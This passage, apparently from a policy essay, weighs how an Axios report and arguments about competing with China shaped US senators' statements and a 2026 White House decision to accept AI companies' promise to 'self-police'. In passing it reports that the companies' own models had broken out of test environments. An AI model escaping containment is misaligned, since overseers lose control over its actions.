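The Axios report clearly caused the senators' statements, which came within about a day and refer to the report or to the alarm inside the companies. Its effect on policy is much less certain. Sanders had already called for limits on advanced AI, and OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra before the story appeared. The companies also had more direct evidence than any rumour, because their own models had broken out of test environments.

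Claims about China may have had their largest effect by preventing decisions, which is hard to trace. In the autumn of 2026, after the summer's incidents and with both Altman and Amodei asking for a slower pace, the White House settled for a promise by the companies to "self-police". Trump had rejected stricter rules while insisting that the United States must stay ahead of China. He distrusts regulation and might have done the same without a foreign rival, but he would have had a harder time justifying it to the senators who wanted a law.
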